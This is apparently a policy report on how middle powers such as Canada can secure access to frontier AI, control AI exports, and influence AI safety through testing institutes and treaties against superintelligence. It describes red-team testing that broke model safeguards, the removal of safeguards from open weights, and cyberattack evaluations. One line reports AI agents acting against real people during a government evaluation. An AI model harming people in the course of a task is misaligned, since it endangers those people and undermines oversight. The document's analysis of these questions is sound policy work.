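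Leicht's preferred use of energy is to trade it for access to American models. A government offers an American developer land, power and fast permits for a large data centre. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, pays for the data centre and uses it for inference (running finished models for customers). In exchange, the developer promises in the contract that any model on sale in the United States will also be on sale in the host country.

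Leicht advises governments to sign contracts with AI developers instead of agreements with Washington, because unrelated disputes can disrupt talks with Washington. He says talks on a British-American technology agreement ran into American demands about food standards. If Washington later restricted foreign access to AI, a developer with such a contract would have to break it and might lose a data centre, so it would lobby for an exemption.

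A host's main selling point is speed. A big data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build, and Leicht thinks a country that could provide a gigawatt in one to two years would have a good offer. No existing deal includes the guarantee he wants. The United Arab Emirates had trouble even getting permission to import the chips.

The guarantee would not have helped in June, when Americans lost access to Fable 5 too. It also would not cover models like Mythos 5 that developers offer only to selected customers. For those, Leicht thinks the host would also have to meet American security standards, including checks on companies' links to China.

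Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) resisted stricter safeguards on its sales to India, which shows how well a supplier's lobbying can work for a foreign buyer. The lobbying stopped working in 1974, when India's nuclear test made nuclear exports a security issue. Trading compute for access would probably protect a middle power in a similar way, helping in an ordinary trade dispute but much less in a security scare.

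Canada could still ask for more from the foreign cloud companies it is counting on for new capacity. It has much more leverage before it approves their projects than after, as it learned when it tried to add safeguards to CIRUS in 1960.

### Putting adoption first

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should compete at using frontier AI, a race they could win. Countries with working economies and bureaucracies have a great deal to improve, and spending on an uncompetitive model would leave less money for those improvements. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary of the paper, this would not be easy, since governments would need durable guarantees of access, public services that can change quickly, and ways to support citizens if income shifts from wages to the owners of foreign AI companies.

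A popular Chinese open-weight model costs $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for an American frontier model, according to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*. Developers cannot charge much more for a frontier model than its extra quality is worth to users, so competition from open-weight models passes most of the benefit to customers. If this continues, a country can gain a lot from AI without owning any of it.

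Nuclear history offers some support for putting adoption first, since Sweden built a successful reactor industry on foreign fuel and South Korea built one on a foreign design.

But Sweden was safer than an AI importer would be, because it had more time to find another supplier after a cut-off. The better a country is at adopting American AI, the more of its economy would stop within hours of losing access. Ward-Jackson and McBride also object that adoption alone leaves a country with no fallback.

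The importer's best protection is an alternative supplier, which for most users now means an open-weight model. Whether that is enough depends on how far closed models pull ahead. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a "third stack", a set of open models and varied hardware that depends on neither superpower, and finds it viable only if middle powers agree on common standards for buying and using it. Such standards would cost little compared with a frontier lab, and would make it easier for a hospital or bank to change models in an emergency if it had already tested the replacement and had somewhere to run it.

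## Could exports of sovereign AI repeat the nuclear proliferation failures?

Middle powers that build AI for their own use are already exporting it. France's Mistral publishes weights that anyone may download, the United Arab Emirates has released its Falcon models, and Cohere is expanding from Canada into Germany. Canada delivered the CIRUS reactor to India without a right to inspect it, and A.Q. Khan took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan. AI exports could fail in either of these ways, and a supplier whose model leaks has even less chance of containing the damage. For now the risk from middle powers is small, mainly because stronger Chinese models are free to download.

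### What a supplier controls after each kind of export

A developer keeps the most control over a model when it sells access as a service. The model stays on machines the developer chooses, so the developer can check who the customer is, refuse dangerous requests and close an account. Urenco similarly sells enriched uranium without giving customers access to its centrifuges. But a customer can use a model's answers to train another model, which has no equivalent in uranium sales because nobody can build a centrifuge by studying fuel. A service also gives the buyer the least independence, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June.

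Some customers want the model on their own computers, so the supplier licenses the weights to them. The contract can limit how they use the model and forbid them to pass it on. But once the weights are on a machine the supplier cannot see, it has little more than the customer's promise to rely on, as Canada did after it delivered the CIRUS reactor to India. A licensee can copy weights in minutes, whereas India needed engineers, uranium and heavy water to build another reactor. The supplier could encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips, but it could then shut the model off, which is what many customers want to prevent by having their own copy.

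A developer that openly releases a model's weights cannot tell who has them or take them back, and users can remove the safeguards it trained into the model. The closest nuclear precedent is Khan's theft of centrifuge designs, but Pakistan still had to buy parts in Europe, build a plant and get help from China. Open weights are a finished product, so anyone who downloads them needs only enough chips to run them.

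Chips and data centres are more like reactors and heavy water. They are physical and expensive, and few companies make them, so a supplier can count them, visit them and refuse to send more. Finding out what the buyer did with them is harder. Inspectors can learn how a reactor ran from the plutonium in its used fuel, but a chip keeps no lasting record of the models it trained. The user may also be in another country, renting the machines over the internet. American export law covers nearly all advanced chips, so middle powers have little freedom to export them anyway.

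### Why inspectors cannot count weights

Nuclear inspectors can detect a diversion because the missing uranium or plutonium leaves a shortage in a plant's accounts. This method wouldn't detect someone copying an AI model's weights, because the original file stays where it was.

Copying is also fast. Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and developers commonly store each one in two bytes:

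70 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

Apertus's weights fit on a memory stick and take about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. By comparison, the CIRUS reactor would have taken around ten and a half months to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The largest open-weight models are roughly thirty times bigger than Apertus but would still fit on a portable hard drive. An inspector could check who has access to a developer's weights and how much data leaves the building. Such checks make theft harder, but they cannot prove that no copy exists.

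Chips are easier to track, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to count the chips and check the total against the declared number, with help from tamper-evident cameras. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

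The chips could do some of this work. A chip could time signals to and from several known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a short delay proves that the chip is near the place in question. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometres. Chips could also require a new cryptographic approval at regular intervals and stop working without it.

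If chips needed regular approval from an American company to keep running, middle powers would face a new dependence, because an embargo could stop chips already delivered. Washington could then shut down a Canadian-owned data centre in Toronto almost as quickly as it cut off Fable 5.

Tracking chips also restricts who can train a powerful model more than who can run one. In support of chip controls, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. But someone who downloads the model's weights benefits from that computing power without needing the chips used to train it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

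For this reason *Superintelligence Strategy* does not rely on chips alone. It says that model weights that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction are "irreversibly proliferated" once they are public, and suggests that publishing them may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. It proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

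The paper focuses on terrorists and small hostile states, whereas nuclear suppliers worried mostly about the governments they sold to. An AI exporter could sell to a trustworthy government and still end up supplying criminals if one employee copied the model file.

### How dangerous are open-weight models now?

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from three to ten months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, looked for older closed models with similar scores, and also ran tests on simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the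 developer's own, more flattering estimate. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from nine public tests and eight private ones.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on AISI's 2026 tests | Cybersecurity | 4–7, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 on average |
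| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CFR, quoting DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 3–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that some of the lower figures understate how far open models lag. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI put the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. CFR thinks it may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their own research.

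The most detailed test of misuse is a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about half. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluation concludes that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network. A real attack would usually be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

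These scores probably understate how useful an open model is to a criminal. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A criminal therefore has to choose between a weaker open model that will help and a stronger one that may refuse and whose developer can close the account.

Weaker models can also do damage if software makers are slow to deliver fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match Mythos 5 in cybersecurity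 in December 2026 or January 2027, but AISI cautions that its results do not predict future gaps.

The open-weight models named in these evaluations are all Chinese. A criminal would have little reason to choose Apertus or one of Mistral's models when stronger ones are free to download. The risk from middle powers would rise if one of them caught up, which is the aim of Canada's investment in Cohere and of Anton Leicht's proposed allied laboratory.

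Cohere and any such laboratory would then have to protect their weights, and there is little public evidence about how well developers in middle powers do this. Canada's record with other research is not encouraging. *Dual-Use Technologies in the Age of Intangibles* (Hinton, 2025) cites findings that researchers at 50 Canadian universities worked with Chinese military institutions on hundreds of projects, and that more than 20 universities shared patents with Huawei. These were open partnerships, so they provide little evidence about how well a company would prevent theft, but they suggest that Canada has been slow to notice where its technology goes.

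Hendrycks and colleagues recommend limiting access to employees who need it, vetting staff and sharing government intelligence about hackers. They intend these measures to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, and consider it implausible to keep out the best-equipped states. If American companies cannot keep those states out, Cohere, a much smaller Canadian company, probably cannot either. Ottawa could still make some of its staged payments to Cohere conditional on independent security tests.

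### The case for releasing weights

For most countries, open weights are the cheapest way to become less dependent on foreign AI companies. In *Sovereignty Is Not Solitude*, Yunusov argues that Canada should make them central to its strategy. She draws on Mark Surman, the executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, who separates four kinds of control: where the machines are, what the licence allows, who can change the software remotely, and whether users can modify it. Surman argues that a foreign company's closed model may run in a Canadian data centre and provide only the first.

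Open weights do much better on the last two. Yunusov says open source meets all four, but a country still needs chips and a building, and some licences restrict what users may do. Her comparison with the open standards behind the internet is also imperfect, because a published standard tells people how to connect their machines, while published weights give them a working system, including any dangerous capabilities it has.

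Open weights also help safety research. Outsiders can examine the model directly, retrain it, and repeat each other's experiments without the developer's permission. A developer could give selected researchers access to a closed model, but it would then decide who could study it. Releasing a model can also win goodwill. Yunusov quotes the view that the United Arab Emirates' US$300 million Falcon Foundation "won friends in Global South countries", much as Canada hoped to do with CIRUS.

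Supporters can also argue that restraint by one developer achieves little while others keep publishing. Rival sellers undercut Canada's nuclear safeguards in Argentina, and turning to a rival is even easier in AI, where users can download a model for free without negotiating. This argument is a good defence of releasing Apertus, which was weaker than existing open models, but it cannot justify releasing a model more dangerous than any already available. Canada used a similar excuse for CIRUS, but AI developers can at least check whether the argument holds by testing a new model against the best open one before they publish.

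The argument also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing open models. If they stopped, middle powers would have a greater need for their own open models, and releasing a strong one would add more to the risk.

### Existing and proposed export rules

China has begun to regulate those releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day. The public consultation closed on 15 November. The draft in effect restricts exports in which the supplier loses control of the model. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

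荣 (Rong, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, explains which models the draft would restrict. A model needs to meet only one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Companies would need permission to sell or license the technology behind such a model to foreigners, or to install an unreleased one on servers abroad. The draft bans some exports outright, including AI that generates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it also bans exporting the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data.

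Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt from the restriction. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but meets the ranking test. Its developer has already published the complete weights, so restricting it would have no practical effect. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters, is not exempt.

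China's commerce ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that developers will need some form of approval for new open releases. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval. AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that in July officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. China has been willing to approve releases so far, but it could use the same process to stop them. A middle power would then keep any model it had already downloaded, but it might wait a long time for a better one.

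China also controls who owns its AI companies. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least US$2 billion. According to Rong, Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it by August. Canada can also block foreign takeovers, which could keep Cohere's weights and staff from passing to a foreign owner but would not stop individual researchers from leaving.

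In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a similar American rule, which required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and also exempted open weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply. The United States still controls exports of advanced chips, and the order against Anthropic showed that it can use export law against a service even without a general rule on weights.

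### What conditions could a middle power enforce?

| Export | Useful conditions | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a service | Identity checks, monitoring, no training of rival models on the answers | Refusing requests or closing the account |
| Licensed weights | Approved machines, security audits, no transfer without consent | Lawsuits and withholding updates |
| Open weights | Safety tests before release | None after release |
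| Data centres and chips | Inventories, site visits, checks on remote users | Withholding licences and replacement chips, mostly under American control |

Identity checks let a supplier give customers different levels of access. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a verified virologist could use capabilities the developer withholds from new anonymous accounts. The developer could withdraw that access if the customer tried to get around the safeguards. Canada could require such checks of any Canadian company that sells a sufficiently capable model abroad.

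A supplier of licensed weights can deny the next version to a customer that breaks its contract, which matters because a frontier model falls behind within months. Canada had no similar leverage with CIRUS, which ran for half a century. The threat works best on banks and government departments that want to stay current, but it doesn't make the copy they already have any less dangerous.

The contract could also cover models that the buyer makes from the original. In 1974, Canada similarly extended its conditions to plutonium produced in reactors it had supplied. Inspectors can measure plutonium, but an exporter might struggle to prove that a buyer had trained a new model on the original's answers. An AI version of full-scope safeguards, covering everything a buyer does with AI, would be even harder to verify. An exporter could more realistically ask a buyer to declare all its large data centres,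 since Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared ones.

An open model's licence can prohibit crime, but criminals will ignore it, so a government has to act before release. It could require developers to compare a new model with the best one already available for download, and let them publish if the new one added little danger. Otherwise, the developer could sell access as a service while software companies used the model to find and fix flaws in their products, then publish the weights later. Waiting would be much less useful for a model with an expert virologist's skills, because software updates can't protect people from new pathogens.

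## Can middle powers influence the safety of frontier AI?

The most capable AI models are American and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese, so export rules for Canadian or French companies would not affect them. To make those models safer, a middle power has to influence developers in another country. It can offer them testing they find useful, attach conditions to something they need, or join other governments in demanding limits. Britain has done the most to offer testing, and the European Union has done the most to attach conditions to market access. Coalitions to demand limits are still proposals.

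### What Britain's institute tests, and on whose terms

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. AISI is part of the science ministry and has no regulatory powers. Its staff measure how well models can attack computer networks or help someone make biological weapons, and they try to break the safeguards meant to prevent this. They also research less obvious risks, and have published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. When a developer gives AISI access to a model before release, AISI reports what it finds and the company decides what to change.

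The company also decides whether to share the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI cannot compel anyone to share a model, and that Parliament would have to pass a law to change this. In a similar agreement with Australia, Anthropic promised to share its findings on new capabilities and risks, take part in joint evaluations and work with Australian researchers. It said the agreement mirrored its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

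British testing has changed some products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, citing the science ministry's annual report. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described strengthening their safeguards after British and American government testers had broken through them. The companies chose which examples to publish, so we cannot tell how much advice they ignored. AISI also wrote Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes now use. That gives Britain some influence over how other governments measure danger, even where it has no access to the models itself.

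Testing also lets a government check what a company claims. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, some people suspected the claim was marketing. AISI found that Mythos could break into weakly protected systems in a simulation without human help, but AISI could not determine whether it would succeed against well-defended ones, The Logic reported. Anthropic's executives were meanwhile briefing Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on the company's safety protocols.

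The tests carry their own risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of them, and resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Which governments got access to Mythos

Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, through Project Glasswing, to let them fix flaws in their software before criminals found them. European governments were mostly left out. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model. According to The Decoder, the German agency had not been able to test the model.

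The European Union got an offer after weeks of negotiation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Glasswing. The next day Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese banks, according to *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. A list that Capital Brief took from the Financial Times named NATO and 15 countries:

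- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, which share intelligence with the United States;
- France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden;
- India, Japan and South Korea.

Canada received the model through its Centre for Cyber Security. Solomon said it would help defenders understand vulnerabilities and protect government services, but BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* observed that Canada still depended on an American company's goodwill. Most of these governments wanted Mythos for a different purpose from AISI's. Using the model to find holes in its own network makes an agency safer, but gives it no say in how Anthropic trains or releases the next one.

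Ten days later the export-control order cut off foreign users. The EU lost its access within days of being offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June Washington let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Once the controls ended, Anthropic began working with officials to readmit foreign partners. Governments also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7 that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. In July CNBC reported that the White House now approved who joined Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access lists, although the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

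### Seventeen days without early access

In September Washington interrupted AISI's access too. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official explaining that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier ...". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

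Seventeen days after the first report, the Telegraph wrote that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer line on international safety work. But Washington may not have been the only obstacle. Kelly writes that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model within the previous month.

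The interruption probably did little direct harm. AISI could still test the public versions, although safeguards on those versions hide some of what a model can do, and a company can fix a flaw more easily before release. It did more damage to confidence in the arrangement. Swedish seismologists could record a Soviet nuclear test without Moscow's permission, whereas AISI can examine an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees and the White House does not object.

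Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for private British testing firms, which the national accreditation body could certify. They also suggest that it take up neglected research such as verification (ways to check what others are doing with AI). They think Britain could be an honest broker in this work because it is neither of the AI superpowers. Both proposals would use AISI's strongest asset, its technical staff, on work that no foreign government can stop. But China may doubt the neutrality of an institute that has tested Chinese models jointly with the American government.

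### Canada's institute, the international network and Bengio's report

Canada opened its own AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute works mainly through research, some of it chosen by scientists and some directed by the government. This research can add to knowledge about safety without access to unreleased models, but it is less likely to change a particular model. When Anthropic listed the institutes that had arrangements like the Australian agreement, it did not mention Canada's.

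An international network of institutes, launched the same month, lets smaller members compare methods and run joint tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan. But pooling skills does not give the members a model to test. Delegates from the institutes met in Seoul in July 2026, unsettled by the American limits on Mythos. They asked only that the United States share relevant information before it took similar action again, according to Yoo (2026), *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

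Canada's most visible contribution has come through Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley summit, and its first two full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. In it, experts from many countries review the evidence on what AI can do, what might go wrong and how well existing protections work. They make no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same summary.

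The Geneva seismologists also stayed out of the argument over whether to ban nuclear tests, but they designed a monitoring system that a treaty could later use. Bengio's report describes risks, and somebody else would have to design a way to check compliance with any agreement. Its influence on developers is hard to separate from the influence of everything else they read. The United Nations began publishing its own scientific report in 2026. Chatham House urged the UN to use it to build trusted, shared evidence, and hoped the meeting where it was presented would lead to more cooperation among middle powers.

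### Have supply and market power served safety?

The clearest case is the European Union's AI Act. The Act applies to any company that sells a large general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model could pose a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to evaluate such a model itself, a power that AISI lacks. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, and the Commission was due to gain the power to impose them in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice on how to comply, but Meta refused.

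Europe can do this because companies want its customers. But the main duties apply when a model is sold in the EU, so a developer could avoid them by keeping its most dangerous model for internal research. The US government could also forbid a company to share a model that the EU had demanded. The company would then have to break US rules, break EU rules or leave the European market, and June's events suggest it would obey the US government first.

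American companies also lobby against foreign rules. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, cites 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about laws in more than 40 countries. Canada was among the main targets, along with the EU and Brazil. The most common complaints were about limits on moving data across borders, followed by digital taxes and cloud rules, so they are better evidence of general resistance to regulation than of opposition to safety testing. The Centre also criticises the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, for loosening data protections in the name of competitiveness.

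It recommends that middle powers coordinate. They could apply existing consumer, labour and competition laws to AI, require audits in government contracts, and make trade agreements conditional on common standards. Canada is badly placed to lead this because its own AI bill, C-27, died before becoming law, so it would be asking foreign developers to accept rules it has not adopted at home.

Chip-making equipment gives the Netherlands and Japan a more powerful tool. Both restrict its sale to China under American pressure, mainly for national security. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants American allies to bargain with such supplies for access to frontier models on the same terms as American companies. He would also have them bargain with data-centre sites, as in Anton Leicht's compute-for-access deals.

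A host government could also ask for safety commitments. Canada might approve a large American data centre only if the developer reported serious incidents and let Canadian officials test models before they run there. But a government that asks for testing, guaranteed access, jobs and cheap computing at once is likely to get less of each, and ministers who want access most will give up testing to get it. Canadian officials made a similar choice in the 1960s, when they put reactor sales to India ahead of inspections at CIRUS.

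### A middle-power agreement against superintelligence

Some people who work on AI risk want middle powers to stop the AI race. They mainly fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. One proposed agreement for middle powers assumes that once AI can do most AI research, the leading country's systems will also improve fastest. Its lead would then keep growing until it could overpower every other country.

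Middle powers have little chance of winning a race to build superintelligence. They could ally themselves with a superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins, a strategy the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". This can work only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war with its rival. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the superpower violated its sovereignty. The proposal concludes that most middle powers should try to prevent anyone, including their own ally, from building superintelligence.

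Canada made a bet similar to the Vassal's Wager when it relied on American nuclear weapons, and the United States did not use them to take away its independence. But the Soviet Union balanced American power for most of that time, and the proposal assumes that nobody could balance a country with superintelligence. If AI progress slows before AI can automate research, the wager becomes an ordinary alliance, and the case for extreme measures is much weaker.

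The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and stop buying AI services from them. Countries that continued dangerous research outside an inspection system would face stronger export controls, then targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. Members would set the limits and penalties in advance, so that outsiders knew what to expect and members acted together. In extreme cases, the agreement would treat dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defence.

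#### Would the pressure work?

The membership threshold is harder to reach than it looks. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together produce roughly 30% of the world's output at market exchange rates, but have only about 9% of its people. Adding India alone would close the population gap. Without India or China, the coalition would need most of the other very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. India's record gives little reason to expect it to join, because it refused to sign the NPT partly over its objection that the treaty protected the countries that already had nuclear weapons.

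Retaliation would begin before the coalition was strong. Members would give up AI services their own companies use, and the United States could raise tariffs or withdraw military protection. According to the proposal, acting in unison spreads the harm from retaliation, and each new member increases the disadvantage of staying outside. If the coalition grew large enough, each superpower could gain an advantage over the other by joining, which might lead them to cooperate instead of race.

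That could happen, but nuclear suppliers moved slowly at first. Canada adopted full-scope safeguards in 1976, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not follow until 1992. The drafters accept that their agreement would work only if countries joined early. A superpower that believed it was close to ASI might accept even total isolation for a while if it expected to win permanently.

Force is the weakest part of the plan. Iraq could not strike back effectively after Israel bombed Osirak, but the United States and China have nuclear weapons. A threat to attack their data centres would be hard to believe, and carrying it out could cause a worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent.

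### The draft treaty led by Washington and Beijing

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty with the opposite starting point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would put the United States and China on an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other countries would join later, attracted by security and access to AI for permitted uses, or pushed by sanctions. The council could admit states with particular leverage over AI, which might include the Netherlands or South Korea.

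The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about US$500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could make a small run as dangerous as a large one. MIRI's *Summary* adds that members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing ASI.

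These limits would end most sovereign AI training. Even Switzerland's Apertus used about six times the limit. The 10,000-chip cluster for training a "good enough" model in a crisis would reach it in roughly 28 hours. Countries could still run existing models, so a middle power would keep a fallback but could not train a replacement at that scale.

A common objection is that a country outside the treaty could build ASI while the members held back. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might give them a couple of years. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect holdouts even if some countries didn't join. This is plausible while so few countries can make the chips. It also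 gives the chip industry's suppliers some bargaining power, because the superpowers would need their help to enforce the ban.

The treaty is technically more convincing than the middle-power agreement because it starts with the countries that have most of the computing power. But its drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist, and middle powers could do little to create it. The middle-power agreement starts with governments that may be easier to persuade but have far less control over the outcome.

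### Davidson's plan to bind American AI

Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence under American jurisdiction, and imagines the United States eventually producing as much as 99% of the world's output. He advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States beat China in return for continued access to the technology. They would invest in AI companies, host data centres and build the factories and robots that make AI useful.

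If Washington refused access, the middle powers would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand kill switches on American data centres so they could retaliate if the United States withdrew access once it no longer needed them. Davidson admits that the threat to turn to China is far outside what politicians would now consider. It would also expose Japan and South Korea to a neighbour they rely on the United States to deter.

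He adds a second stage in case this leverage runs out. Allies should first ask for a pause, but also demand that superintelligence itself refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, whoever gives the order. Under these terms, the United States could still grow far richer than everyone else. In the optimistic case, it would accept because it would give up little that it wanted, and other countries would keep trading with it and not threaten its data centres.

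The promise would be hard to make last, because a future president could retrain the system, switch it off or build another one. To prevent this, the United States would have to hand political and military power to AI permanently, which Davidson says might seem "insane" to Americans. Foreign inspectors would have to check both how the model was trained and whether people and other AI systems together could ever overpower it. Davidson compares the second task to predicting the winner of a civil war.

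He suggests that allies make smaller demands now, such as asking to see the written rules for how AI behaves in the American government and asking that military AI obey international law. They could do this without threatening anyone, though it is hard to see why Washington would agree when it restricts even what AISI may test.

| | Middle-power agreement | MIRI's draft treaty | Davidson's plan |
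|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Countries with 20% of world output and people | United States and China | American allies |
| What it limits | Dangerous AI research anywhere | Large training runs and some research | What American AI may do to other countries |
| What a middle power gives up | AI services from non-members | Training its own large models | Some independence from American policy |
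| What could defeat it | Too few members, or retaliation | No deal between the superpowers | No way to make the promise permanent |

### Do sovereign projects add to the race?

A middle power that builds its own frontier model gives the leaders another competitor to worry about. It also becomes the "next closest actor" that could undermine a pause by the US and China. Davidson accepts that more centres of power could mean more racing and more wars, and make it harder to contain dangerous technologies like bioweapons. He advises middle powers against developing frontier models, though mainly because he thinks they could not catch up.

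The politics of sovereignty encourage competition. After the June cut-off, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe described AI as critical infrastructure that others could unplug, and the German member of the European Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to team up with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Fortune (2026) reported that Mistral was in talks to raise US$3.5 billion. These reactions were about dependence on the United States, and nobody quoted there proposed using new AI capacity to make AI safer.

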